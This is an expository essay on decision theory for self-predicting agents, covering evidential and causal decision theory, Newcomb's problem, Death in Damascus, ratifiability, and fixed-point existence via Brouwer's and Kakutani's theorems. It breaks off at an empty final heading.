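# Agents that predict their own actions: fixed points, reflective consistency and the choice of a policy

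## What it means for an agent to have beliefs about its own behaviour

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions based on what it believes and what it wants, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the usual account of a good choice, the agent lists its possible actions, assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, works out how well each action would turn out on average, and takes the best one. This procedure does not use the agent's beliefs about its own action, and many problems can be solved without them.

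An agent's beliefs about its own behaviour matter once the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. A full model of that world has to include the agent's actions, so the agent ends up with probabilities for what it will do. Those probabilities can influence what it does, and can also influence people or machines that know something about how it reasons. Work on such agents comes from philosophy, game theory and agent foundations, a younger field that looks for mathematical descriptions of reasoning and choice.

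### Outside the world and inside it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) draws the basic contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and the only thing he might be unsure of is which game he is playing. He looks for the button presses that bring the highest reward. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as a single unchanging unit that presses buttons.

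Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, because the function would have to describe whatever picks the inputs. Which action she takes is a fact about her environment, and she will only take one, so it is unclear what it means to say that she chose the best action. Alexei can consider pressing a different button by keeping the game as it is and changing the input, but to consider a different action, Emmy has to imagine her world with one of its parts, herself, behaving differently from how it actually does, and it is not obvious what else should change as a result.

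Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. An embedded agent is part of the world it models. Unlike a dualistic agent, it has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, is made of the same stuff as its environment, and can reason about itself and change itself. These differences overlap. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it hard to say where the agent's own output ends.

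### Predicting oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a mathematical treatment of learning among several agents, uses the term *self-prediction* for an agent's forecasting of its own actions along with what it will perceive. A self-prediction can then mean the probabilities that an agent assigns to its own possible actions. An agent that makes such predictions no longer separates its beliefs about itself from its beliefs about everything else. If it learns that it tends to cooperate, it also learns something about any other agent that thinks as it does.

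Suppose a woman sitting in a chair does whatever she expects to do. If she expects to stand up, she stands, and if she expects to stay seated, she stays seated. Either expectation would be correct, so checking them for errors can't determine which one she should hold. A forecast of rain is different, because expecting rain doesn't cause it, and a dry day shows that the forecast was wrong.

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. The real fixed points of squaring, for example, are 0 and 1. Here the function takes a self-prediction and returns the probabilities with which an agent holding it would act. Its fixed points are the self-predictions that are correct because the agent holds them. For the woman in the chair, certainty that she will stand is a fixed point, and so is certainty that she will stay seated. If expecting to stand made her so nervous that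 she stayed seated, her certainty that she would stand would be wrong, so it would not be a fixed point.

The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives a slower example. People who think they are competent believe they can improve, so they work at it and become more competent. People who think they are incompetent see no point in trying and get worse, so each belief is true of the person who holds it. The post also makes the bolder claim that, for an agent with a good enough model of itself, predicting its next action is the same as deciding on it. At least for people, a commenter seems right to reply that someone can know exactly what he will do and still wish he would do something else.

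Philosophers have a related worry about people who predict their own choices. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) begins with a friend who has come into a large sum of money. When you ask what he will do with it, he says he will probably gamble it away at the track. Something is wrong with this answer, because you wanted to know what he had decided and he gave you a prediction. Still, a person who knows his weaknesses ought to plan around them, and he cannot do that without predicting his own behaviour. The paper therefore distinguishes coping responsibly with a foreseen failure from merely acquiescing in it, and uses this distinction to limit how far a self-prediction can be a reason for a choice.

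The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts Isaac Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent has no degrees of belief about which act she will perform while she is still deciding. James Joyce disagreed. Such beliefs are hard to measure, because the standard method is to see which bets the agent will take, and a bet on her own act can change what she does. But this difficulty does not show that she has no such beliefs. Joyce also holds that an agent who regards herself as free need not fit her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand, since those beliefs partly support themselves. Joyce's view seems more plausible for an embedded agent. If others react to what they think the agent will do, it can hardly predict their behaviour without also predicting its own.

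### Two theories of choice

An agent that predicts its own actions still needs a rule for turning its beliefs into a choice. The two main decision theories both rank acts by expected utility, a probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that is best in expectation given the evidence that it performs that act. If S stands for a possible state of the world, P for probability and U for how good an outcome is, the value of an act A is

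V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S),

where the sum runs over all the states and P(S | A) is the probability of S given A. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. It replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S would hold if it were to do A. For a state that the agent cannot influence, that probability is the same whichever act it is considering.

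Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a closed box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds £1,000. The closed box holds £1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates the value of each option for an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction is correct. The evidential formula values the closed box alone at 0.95 × £1,000,000, or £950,000, and both boxes at 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000, or £51,000, so an evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent takes both, because it reasons that its choice cannot change the contents and that taking both brings £1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Philosophers have disagreed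 about which choice is right for more than fifty years.

We can also evaluate the agent's policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation the agent may meet. "Always take one box" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The ex ante value of a policy is its expected value before any situation in which the agent will apply it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the best policy ex ante in Newcomb's problem is to take one box, which agrees with EDT and not with CDT. They then explore whether CDT could agree too, perhaps because the agent should suspect that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make the prediction. If so, its choice helps to fill the box, and even a causal agent may have reason to take only one.

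### Two kinds of consistency

A self-predicting agent can be consistent in two senses. It has consistent beliefs if its self-prediction matches the behaviour that the prediction produces, which is the fixed-point condition. It is reflectively consistent if, after examining how it makes decisions, it would not choose to replace that method.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can predict its own action accurately and still get a poor outcome. Two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent follows causal decision theory (CDT) and assigns probability p to the other's cooperating. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so both defect and each gets 1.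 Either agent could work this out beforehand and correctly predict that it will defect.

If the agent can rewrite its code before anyone copies it, the change will reach both players, so even by causal standards it does best to turn itself into a cooperator and collect 2. If it can rewrite its code only after the copying, the same standards again favour defection. In the first case, the agent would replace its way of deciding even though nothing is wrong with its beliefs about itself. Soares and Fallenstein count this against CDT. Defenders of the theory have a reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives for Newcomb's problem: it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though the act itself is irrational.

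Conversely, an agent may find nothing to change in how it decides and still be wrong about what it will do on a given occasion. So an agent can have either property without the other, though proving this first requires exact definitions of both.

Reflective stability is a stronger condition than reflective consistency. According to the Alignment Forum entry *reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. A satisficer, an agent content with any option that is good enough, is reflectively consistent because it would approve of building another satisficer. But it is not reflectively stable, because it might equally approve of building an agent that always seeks the best option, since that too would be good enough. Results about which properties agents preserve are called "tiling" results. Early work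 studied agents that had to prove in advance that their actions met some criterion. Löb's theorem, a result in logic that restricts what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, was an obstacle to this work. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results for agents that maximise expected utility instead.

### The 4-or-3 problem

Suppose a baker opens on Sundays only if he thinks you will come, and he bases this on what you yourself expect to do. You would rather walk to the bakery for fresh bread than eat breakfast at home, but you would rather eat at home than find the bakery closed. The 4-or-3 problem gives this choice numbers. An agent chooses between act A, which is worth 4 if a forecaster predicted A and 0 otherwise, and act B, which is always worth 3. The forecaster relies on the agent's self-prediction, so if the agent is sure it will choose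 a particular act, the forecaster predicts that act.

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 4 | 0 |
| Agent chooses B | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the agent believes "I will choose A". The forecast is then A, so A pays 4 and B pays 3. The agent chooses A, and its belief is true. Now suppose it believes "I will choose B". The forecast is then B, so A pays nothing and B still pays 3. The agent chooses B, and its belief is again true. In the second case the agent earns 3 when it might have earned 4, but it has made no mistake about the forecast, the payoffs or itself. The case where the agent is only partly confident of its choice requires some calculation, which is given with the exact statement of the problem.

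In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent takes both boxes whatever it expects itself to do, because taking both is better under either prediction. In the 4-or-3 problem, neither act is better under both predictions, so which act is better depends on what the agent expects to do. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) use "Decision Dependence" for the general claim that what a person ought to do, in light of her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do.

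Not every expectation supports itself as these two do. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an agent who may take a red, a green or a transparent box. The transparent box always holds £100. If a demon predicted that she would take red, it put £120 in the red box and £130 in the green. If it predicted green, it put £90 in the red and £70 in the green. If it predicted transparent, it put £100 in each. If she thinks the three predictions equally likely, red is her best choice, with an average of about £103 against £100 for either of the others. But once she leans towards red, she should suspect that the demon predicted this, and green looks better. If she then leans towards green, transparent looks better.

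The old story of the man who meets Death in Damascus is a worse case. He can either stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is a good predictor, will wait wherever he expects the man to be. If the man is sure he will stay, he had better flee, and if he is sure he will flee, he had better stay, so acting on either belief makes it false.

A theory of self-predicting agents must therefore begin by specifying exactly how a self-prediction changes the action. Because of cases like the man in Damascus, it must then show that a consistent self-prediction exists. Where there are several, as in the 4-or-3 problem, it must find them and determine whether any is privileged. To choose well among them, the agent needs a way to value actions it does not expect to take, and then a rule for choosing. The rule yields a policy, and one can test whether the agent would keep that policy on reflection. These steps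 assume that the agent knows how the world responds to its beliefs. The remaining questions are whether it could learn this from experience, whether an agent that starts from a very general prior could do all of this together, and how much consistency leaves open to choice.

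## Writing down how a self-prediction changes the action

Take an agent with two possible acts, A and B, and let p be the probability it gives to choosing A. Its probability for B is then 1 − p, so this one number is its whole self-prediction. The response map f takes each possible p and returns the probability with which an agent holding that self-prediction would choose A. The self-prediction is a fixed point when

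p = f(p).

On a graph of f with p on the horizontal axis, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal line f(p) = p. With more than two acts, p becomes a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and f turns one such list into another.

Calculating f requires knowing how the agent turns its self-prediction p into an act. The agent might choose the act with the best causal consequences, given what p implies about the forecast. It might instead evaluate each act by conditioning on it, as an evidential agent does. Or a mechanism might convert p into an act without comparing acts at all. These rules can give different fixed points in the same problem.

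### The causal best reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses a Rolex to illustrate the difference between evidential and causal probabilities. Owning one is good evidence that a woman is rich, but buying one makes her poorer. A causal agent counts only the effects of its act, so it leaves the probability of a forecast it cannot influence unchanged.

The self-prediction comes in through that earlier probability. Suppose a forecaster errs with probability δ, whichever act the agent performs. The agent's probability that the forecast is A is then

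P(forecast A) = p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ.

The agent cannot change the forecast, but when it changes its mind about what it will do, it also changes its mind about what the forecast was. In Fusco's treatment, its trust in the forecaster stays constant. As the agent becomes more confident that it will do A, it also becomes more confident that A was forecast, but δ does not change.

In the 4-or-3 problem, the simplest forecaster knows p and forecasts A with probability p, independently of what the agent then does. A is therefore worth 4p and B is worth 3. The agent does best to choose B if p is below 3/4 and A if p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the acts tie, and every way of choosing between them is a best reply, including choosing A with probability 3/4. (Strictly, f returns a set of probabilities at the tie, and p is a fixed point if it belongs to that set.) The fixed points are therefore 0, 3/4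 and 1.

An agent that chooses A with probability p against this forecaster earns on average

p × 4p + (1 − p) × 3 = 4p² − 3p + 3,

which comes to 3, 3 and 4 at the three fixed points. Mixing at 3/4 earns no more than always choosing B, because A is itself worth only 3 there.

The point at which A and B tie depends on how reliable the forecaster is. If the forecaster is right nine times in ten, A is worth 3.6 to an agent certain of choosing A and 0.4 to an agent certain of choosing B, and the two options tie at p = 0.8125. If the forecaster is right less than three times in four, A is worth less than 3 even to an agent certain of choosing it, so B is the only fixed point.

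### Conditioning on the act

An evidential agent values each act using the probability of each forecast given that act. Suppose the forecast always matches the act. Then A is worth 4, and B is worth 3 whatever the forecast. The agent therefore takes A for every p, so f(p) = 1 and the only fixed point is p = 1. At this point, B has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability given B divides by zero. The section "Valuing actions the agent does not expect to take" discusses this problem.

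EDT does not always reach this answer. If the forecaster draws independently from p, an EDT agent that knows p learns nothing about the forecast from its own act. It therefore compares 4p with 3, as the causal agent does, and has the same three fixed points. A causal agent still compares 4p with 3 when the forecaster always matches the act, because its probability for a forecast of A is still p. So the two theories disagree here only if the act provides evidence about the forecast beyond what p provides.

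The kind of forecaster also affects what a causal agent earns, so the agent's average earnings at a fixed point can differ from the value it calculates there. At p = 3/4, the agent values both acts at 3. But if the forecast always matches the act, the agent earns 4 when it chooses A and 3 when it chooses B, an average of 3.75.

### An actuator that reads the belief

An actuator is the part of a machine that turns a signal into movement, such as a motor. In the third construction, the actuator reads the agent's self-prediction p and performs A with a probability f(p) that depends on it. A decision theory called FixDT uses this construction (see "Choosing among the fixed points"). If f(p) = p for every p, then every self-prediction is a fixed point. Consistency then rules out none of them, and the agent's preferences can only matter through a further rule for choosing among them.

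That result is delicate. Suppose that with a small probability ε the actuator jams and a fair coin settles the act. Then

f(p) = (1 − ε)p + ε/2,

and the only fixed point is 1/2, however small ε is.

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz imagines a robot whose processor chooses among "motor commands", each of which normally sends a current down some wire. The robot has beliefs about what each command is likely to cause (the left arm will rise unless a wall is in the way), but none about what would cause the command. Schwarz leaves out beliefs of the second kind on purpose, so that the robot cannot reason backwards from an act to its causes. A man would make this mistake if he would hire a £2,000 limousine only if he were immensely rich, and hired one on the ground that he would then be rich. An agent with the belief-reading actuator does know what causes its act, because its belief about the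 act is the signal on the wire.

An agent like this seems to be making a decision if its expectation determines what it does and it picks that expectation because of how well things would then go. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer whose thoughts neuroscientists control through a chip in her brain. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She predicts that she will walk, but it would be odd to say that she has decided to, since a decision rests on reasons for acting and her prediction rests on evidence. The neuroscientists would send her out whatever she predicted, whereas an agent with a belief-reading actuator would stay in if it expected to stay in.

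### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

For Newcomb's problem, let p be the agent's probability of taking only the closed box. If the predictor is perfect, p is also the probability that the box contains the £1,000,000. A causal agent values the closed box at £1,000,000p and both boxes at £1,000,000p + £1,000. Taking both is worth £1,000 more at every p, so f is 0 everywhere and its only fixed point is taking both. An imperfect predictor changes both values by the same amount, so the fixed point stays the same. The evidential values given earlier for a 95% reliable prediction, £950,000 for the closed box and £51,000 for both, also don't depend on p, and they make f equal to 1 everywhere.

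In Death in Damascus, let survival be worth 10, death 0, and let the journey to Aleppo cost 1. Write p for the man's probability of staying in Damascus, and suppose that Death waits there with probability p. A causal agent values the two acts as follows:

Damascus: 10(1 − p)

Aleppo: 10p − 1

The man stays in Damascus if p is below 0.55 and flees if p is above it. At 0.55 both acts are worth 4.5, and this is the only fixed point. The disutility of the journey raises the fixed point from 1/2 to 0.55, because Death has to be slightly more likely to be in Damascus than not before fleeing is better.

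The average of 4.5 for each act assumes that Death knows only the man's odds. If Death also foresees how the man's mental coin will land, the man always dies, and his average is −0.45 because he sometimes pays for the journey as well. An evidential agent facing this second Death values staying at 0 and fleeing at −1, so it stays at home.

| | p is the probability of | Causal best reply | Evidential choice, if the forecast always matches the act | Actuator with f(p) = p |
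|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-or-3 problem | A | 0, 3/4, 1 | 1 | every p |
| Newcomb's problem | one box | 0 | 1 | every p |
| Death in Damascus | Damascus | 0.55 | 1 | every p |

In the last column, the outcome depends entirely on the rule for choosing a fixed point. If Death knows only the man's odds, a man who stays with probability p averages (1 − p)(20p − 1). This is highest at p = 0.525, where it is 4.5125, slightly more than the average at the causal fixed point. The causal agent misses this maximum because it takes Death's odds as given when it compares the acts. Anyone choosing p itself can take into account that Death's odds will change with p.

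### Ratifiability as a fixed-point condition

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, added a test to it in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He separated deciding on an act from performing it, since an agent may decide on one thing and end up doing another. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it. In symbols, let D stand for the decision to do A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

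Σ P(S | A and D) × U(A and S) ≥ Σ P(S | B and D) × U(B and S),

where the sums run over the states S.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on the agent's decision. If the agent decides to take one box, the million is probably there, and it is equally likely to be there if the agent then takes both by mistake. Taking both would therefore bring £1,000 more, so one-boxing is not ratifiable, but two-boxing is. Jeffrey thus reached the answer that causal decision theory gives while still using conditional probabilities.

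When the decision carries all the evidence about the forecast, the two sums are the causal values of A and B for an agent certain of A. So A is ratifiable exactly when p = 1 is a fixed point of the causal map. Both acts pass this test in the 4-or-3 problem. Neither passes in Death in Damascus, because a man who has decided to stay would get 0 by staying and 9 by fleeing, and a man who has decided to flee would get −1 by fleeing and 10 by staying. If we extend the test to mixed choices, staying with probability 0.55 passes, because a man certain that he will choose with those odds would do no better by definitely staying or definitely fleeing.

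Jeffrey's own formula needs the gap between deciding and doing. It conditions on "B and D", which would have probability zero if an agent that decided on A were certain to do A. Schwarz points out that ordinary acts always leave some gap, because a person can have a seizure at the wrong moment. He also finds that our ordinary thinking about agency rests on a picture in which we choose among acts of willing, where no gap can arise. He regards these acts as fictions, but the formula would be undefined for an agent that saw its options this way. The causal fixed-point condition avoids this problem because it never conditions on the rejected act.

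### Whether self-knowledge removes the evidence

Ellery Eells argued that an evidential agent with enough self-knowledge would take both boxes without any extra test. Spohn sets out the steps in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*. The prediction and the act are correlated, though neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause. That cause can affect the act only through the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead to the decision. The agent knows these beliefs and desires. Once it has taken them into account, the act gives it no further evidence about the common cause, and therefore none about the prediction.

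Knowledge of the decision situation "screens off" the prediction from the act. P(S | A) and P(S | B) become equal for every state S that the agent cannot influence, so the evidential calculation becomes the causal one. The same reasoning applies to a case where smoking is harmless and a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. A woman who notices the desire already has evidence that she carries the gene, and smoking gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call the noticeable desire a "tickle" and the argument the "tickle defence".

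Some arguments against this defence use mathematical models of deliberation, in which an agent revises its inclinations step by step. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger replies that, when rational deliberation is adequately understood, introspection does break the correlation in some deliberative processes, though he calls his proposal modest.

The argument seems sound for a forecaster who knows only what the agent can know about itself, such as one who draws independently from p. It fails for a forecaster who knows more. Suppose the agent is at p = 3/4 and the forecaster can foresee how the agent's random choice will come out. Knowing p then doesn't weaken the match between forecast and act, so an evidential agent still compares 4 with 3. A problem therefore has to specify what the forecaster can know, and many statements of Newcomb's problem do not.

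Spohn accepts the causal agent's standards and still argues for one-boxing. He supposes that the decision situation is itself the common cause of the prediction and the choice, so that the predictor responds to the agent's being resolved. He compares this with a puzzle in which a scientist offers a large reward for intending, by midnight, to drink a mildly nasty toxin at noon the next day. If an early resolve brings the reward, it is worth resolving to drink, and a resolved person then drinks. The parallel change to the smoking story is to let the desire itself cause the cancer, in which case it is better not to have the desire. The weak point, as Spohn admits, is that an agent who first hears of the boxes when standing in front of them must somehow have been committed to one-boxing all along. He suggests that deliberation can uncover a commitment that was already there, which seems true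 of some decisions but is hard to believe of this one.

### The objection that deliberation excludes prediction

So far, the agent has had a probability for an act it is still deciding about, but Levi and Spohn hold that it should not have one. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of its options, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. In the 4-or-3 problem, the weak thesis would remove the fixed points 0 and 1 and leave 3/4, where the agent earns no more than B yields, while the strong thesis would remove p altogether.

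Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, requires only that every option remain a serious possibility, which is a weaker condition than Rabinowicz's weak thesis. An event can have probability 0 and still be seriously possible, such as an endless run of fair coin tosses in which the proportion of heads never converges to one half. So an agent might hold p = 1 and still regard B as a serious possibility. But an agent absolutely certain that it will do A would have no choice left to make.

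Spohn uses betting in an argument for the strong thesis. Suppose we measure a person's probability for an event by the price he thinks fair for a bet on it, divided by the prize. Now offer him a bet on his own act A, which he likes less than B by 4 units. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a net gain of 5, so he takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but its net gain is only 2, so he refuses. His willingness to bet depends on the net gain rather than the ratio, so the method does not yield a probability for A. Rabinowicz objects that the man takes the first bet only if he is sure he will then do A, which the weak thesis rules out.

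The argument works without this certainty. It is enough that the offer of a bet makes A more likely, since a betting price that changes the probability of A cannot measure what that probability was before the offer. But Rabinowicz notes that people then couldn't have probabilities for their future acts either, because a bet on those would also give them a motive, yet Levi himself allows predictions of one's later choices. Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for its options, and concludes that betting rates are not always a good measure of belief.

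He also describes an arrangement that would avoid the problem in principle. The agent commits to either buying or selling a bet on A, at price C and prize S, with no idea which the other party will require. Buying is worth P(A)S − C on average, and selling is worth C − P(A)S. An agent that judges the commitment by its worse side will accept only if both values are zero, which requires C/S = P(A). If the agent's probability for A is 0.6 and the prize is 10, it accepts only at a price of 6. The arrangement shows that act-probabilities can have some tie to behaviour, but it is not a practical way to measure them, because agents rarely have no idea what the other party will want.

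Levi's main argument also starts from a bet but reaches a different conclusion. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and someone offers it a bet that it will do a. It can combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. Doing a and taking the bet is at least as good as any other combination at any price up to the full prize, so the agent's betting rate on a is 1. If that rate is its probability, the agent is certain that it will choose a, and b was not an option. Principles of rational choice would then never rule out any option, because every option would already be a best one.

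Rabinowicz replies that someone willing to do two things together need not be willing to do either alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi answers that an agent choosing among combinations controls the whole combination and so cannot have such doubts. Levi seems right about the choice he describes, but his answer also means that the bet measures what the agent is prepared to do, which is not obviously the same as what it believes it will do.

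By 2007 Levi's thesis was that an agent's probabilities for its present options are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He does not claim that an agent who has them is incoherent. Spohn made a similar point in the 1970s, arguing that the agent chooses the act it likes most, regardless of how probable that act is.

This is the part of the objection that bears most directly on the response map, and in the problems above it looks mistaken. Rabinowicz cites Death in Damascus, where a growing inclination to stay makes Death more likely to be in Damascus and so makes fleeing more attractive. The act a man likes most depends there on how probable he thinks his acts are. The connection can also be written down exactly. If E is any event whose probability depends on whether the agent does A, then

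P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Let E be a forecast that the agent will do A, made by a forecaster who is right nine times in ten whether or not the agent does A. If the agent gives E a probability of 0.7, this implies a probability for A of (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. So an agent that is not allowed to assign a probability to A is not allowed to assign one to E either, and a causal agent needs the probability of E to put a value on A.

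Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that if people had no probabilities for their own actions while deliberating, the problems would extend well beyond decision theory. For instance, this would violate the rule that beliefs should change only by conditioning on evidence, because when a person began to deliberate she would lose probabilities she held yesterday, and when she stopped she would regain them. She would also lose probabilities for events that depend on her choice. A man choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq, could have no opinion on whether she will worry.

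Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, treat such gaps as ordinary. An airport arrivals board shows nothing reliable while its flaps are turning. A detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it, and is now considering new evidence, has not yet formed a new opinion. They think that a deliberating agent is also in the middle of an update, and that much of the dispute is about whether to call its state during the update a "credence". On this view, the response map could still describe where deliberation can end, and a fixed point would be a belief that the agent has no further reason to revise.

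The disagreement with Joyce may be partly verbal as well. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce extends his view that such beliefs partly support themselves, arguing that the evidence an agent creates this way can outweigh any earlier correlation between acts and states. Such beliefs differ from forecasts of someone else's behaviour, and one could call them intentions. Liu and Price argue elsewhere that this principle amounts to Levi's thesis in different terms.

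### If the objection held

EDT would lose less than one might expect. It needs the probability of each forecast given each act, and Rabinowicz argues that an agent could have these without having probabilities for the acts themselves. If the forecaster is right nine times in ten whichever act the agent performs, an agent using EDT would compare 3.6 with 3 and choose A. But the agent could not know much more without also having a probability for A, which it is not supposed to have. If it also believed that, given either forecast, it would act as forecast nine times in ten, the two beliefs together would fix the probability of A at exactly 1/2.

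Other people, such as a forecaster or a designer, could still use the response map. They can work out what the agent would do under each self-prediction and look for the fixed points, since they are not the ones deliberating. On Levi's view, the agent may do the same for a choice it will face tomorrow, so it could still plan. Much of game theory would still work too, since a player can usually rely on beliefs about the other players' rationality without predicting his own move. Rabinowicz is less sure about results that assume shared probabilities over everyone's actions, such as Robert Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on a common signal.

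The belief-reading actuator would need only a change of name. If p is an intention rather than a belief, the actuator still turns it into an act, and the solutions of p = f(p) are the intentions that the agent carries out with the probability it intends. But the causal agent could no longer do its own calculation at the moment of choice. It could not work out what A is worth in the 4-or-3 problem, and the man in Damascus could not work out that staying and fleeing are each worth 4.5.

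## Showing that a consistent self-prediction exists

Consider an agent that acts exactly when it gives acting a probability below 1/2. If p is its probability of acting, its response map is

f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

Since f only takes the values 0 and 1, a fixed point would have to be 0 or 1. But f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so f has no fixed point, and any prediction this agent makes about itself is wrong.

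On a graph, the curve runs along the top until p reaches 1/2 and then drops to the bottom, and the diagonal passes through the gap. We can close the gap by replacing the drop with a steep, continuous slope, or by adding a vertical line at 1/2, so that the agent may act with any probability at that point. Brouwer's theorem applies to the first case and Kakutani's to the second. Both guarantee a fixed point in a wide range of problems, but they require different assumptions about the agent.

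### A curve that must cross the diagonal

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. A continuous function has no jumps. A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, and convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible self-predictions of an agent with two acts form the interval from 0 to 1, and those of an agent with three acts form a triangle. Both sets are compact and convex.

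For two acts the proof is short. Let g(p) = f(p) − p. Since f(0) is at least 0, g(0) is at least 0, and since f(1) is at most 1, g(1) is at most 0. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere, and f(p) = p at that point. With three or more acts this argument fails, and the theorem is much harder to prove.

The theorem fails without its conditions on the set. If an agent could only be certain of acting or certain of not acting, the set would contain just 0 and 1 and would not be convex. The map that swaps them has no fixed point. Under the weak thesis that Rabinowicz distinguished, the set would leave out 0 and 1 and so would not be compact. The only fixed point of the continuous map f(p) = p/2 is 0, so an agent with this map that could not be certain how it would choose would have no consistent self-prediction.

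To smooth the agent that acts below 1/2, suppose the mechanism that reads p makes a random error of up to ε in either direction, with all errors equally likely. For p within ε of 1/2, the agent then acts with probability

f(p) = 1/2 − (p − 1/2)/(2ε),

and elsewhere it behaves as before. If ε is 0.01, the agent acts with probability 0.75 at p = 0.495 and with probability 0.5 at p = 0.5. So 1/2 is now a fixed point, and it remains one however small ε is.

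In the forum post *FixDT* (2023), Demski considers why to require continuity. He takes the map to represent the agent's own view of how the world responds to its beliefs, which may differ from how the world really responds. Continuity can then be a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. The agent can believe in a very steep slope around 1/2, but not in a perfectly sharp drop.

This is plausible for an agent that can only measure its own beliefs roughly, as is presumably true of any physical agent. It helps less if something else can read those beliefs more accurately than the agent can. Suppose the agent believes its response map has the slope and settles on 1/2, but the mechanism reads p without error. The agent will then certainly not act, although it gave acting a probability of 1/2. Its belief is a fixed point of the map it believes in, but not of its actual response map.

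### Letting an indifferent agent randomise

Kakutani's theorem lets the response map return a set F(p) of allowed responses to a self-prediction p, as happens at the tie in the 4-or-3 problem. A fixed point is then a p that belongs to F(p). As before, the possible self-predictions must form a compact convex set. Each F(p) must also be non-empty, convex and closed (it includes its own edges). F must have a "closed graph", meaning that if a sequence of self-predictions approaches p, and a sequence of allowed responses to them approaches q, then q is an allowed response to p.

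The causal best reply meets these conditions in any problem with finitely many acts whose values change continuously with p. Some act is always best, so F(p) is never empty. Any mixture of equally good best acts is also a best reply, so F(p) is convex. An act that is best at a sequence of self-predictions approaching p is at least tied for best at p, so the graph is closed. A causal agent therefore has a consistent self-prediction in any such problem. For the man in Damascus, the consistent self-prediction is that he stays with probability 0.55.

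Here we assume that an agent facing a tie may randomise at whatever odds make its belief correct. At 0.55, staying and fleeing are worth the same to the man, so he has no reason to prefer those odds to any others. If he always fled when the two acts tied, f(0.55) would be 0 and he would have no fixed point. The agent that acts below 1/2 has no fixed point for the same reason, because its rule specifies a single act at exactly 1/2. Adding the vertical line to its graph turns it into a different agent that is indifferent at 1/2.

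Smoothing avoids relying on ties, but the agent then sometimes takes the worse action. Suppose the man's chance of staying falls steadily from 1 at p = 0.54 to 0 at p = 0.56. His fixed point is then about 0.549, where staying is worth 4.51 and fleeing 4.49. He flees about 45% of the time even though fleeing is slightly worse. A steeper slope reduces the loss, but only the vertical line removes it.

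Keisler traces the use of such arguments in game theory to John von Neumann's 1928 proof of the minimax theorem, which concerns games where one player's gain is the other's loss, and to John Nash's work in the 1950s. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only his own strategy, which may assign probabilities to several acts. Nash used Brouwer's theorem to show that equilibria exist.

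### A language that contains its own probabilities

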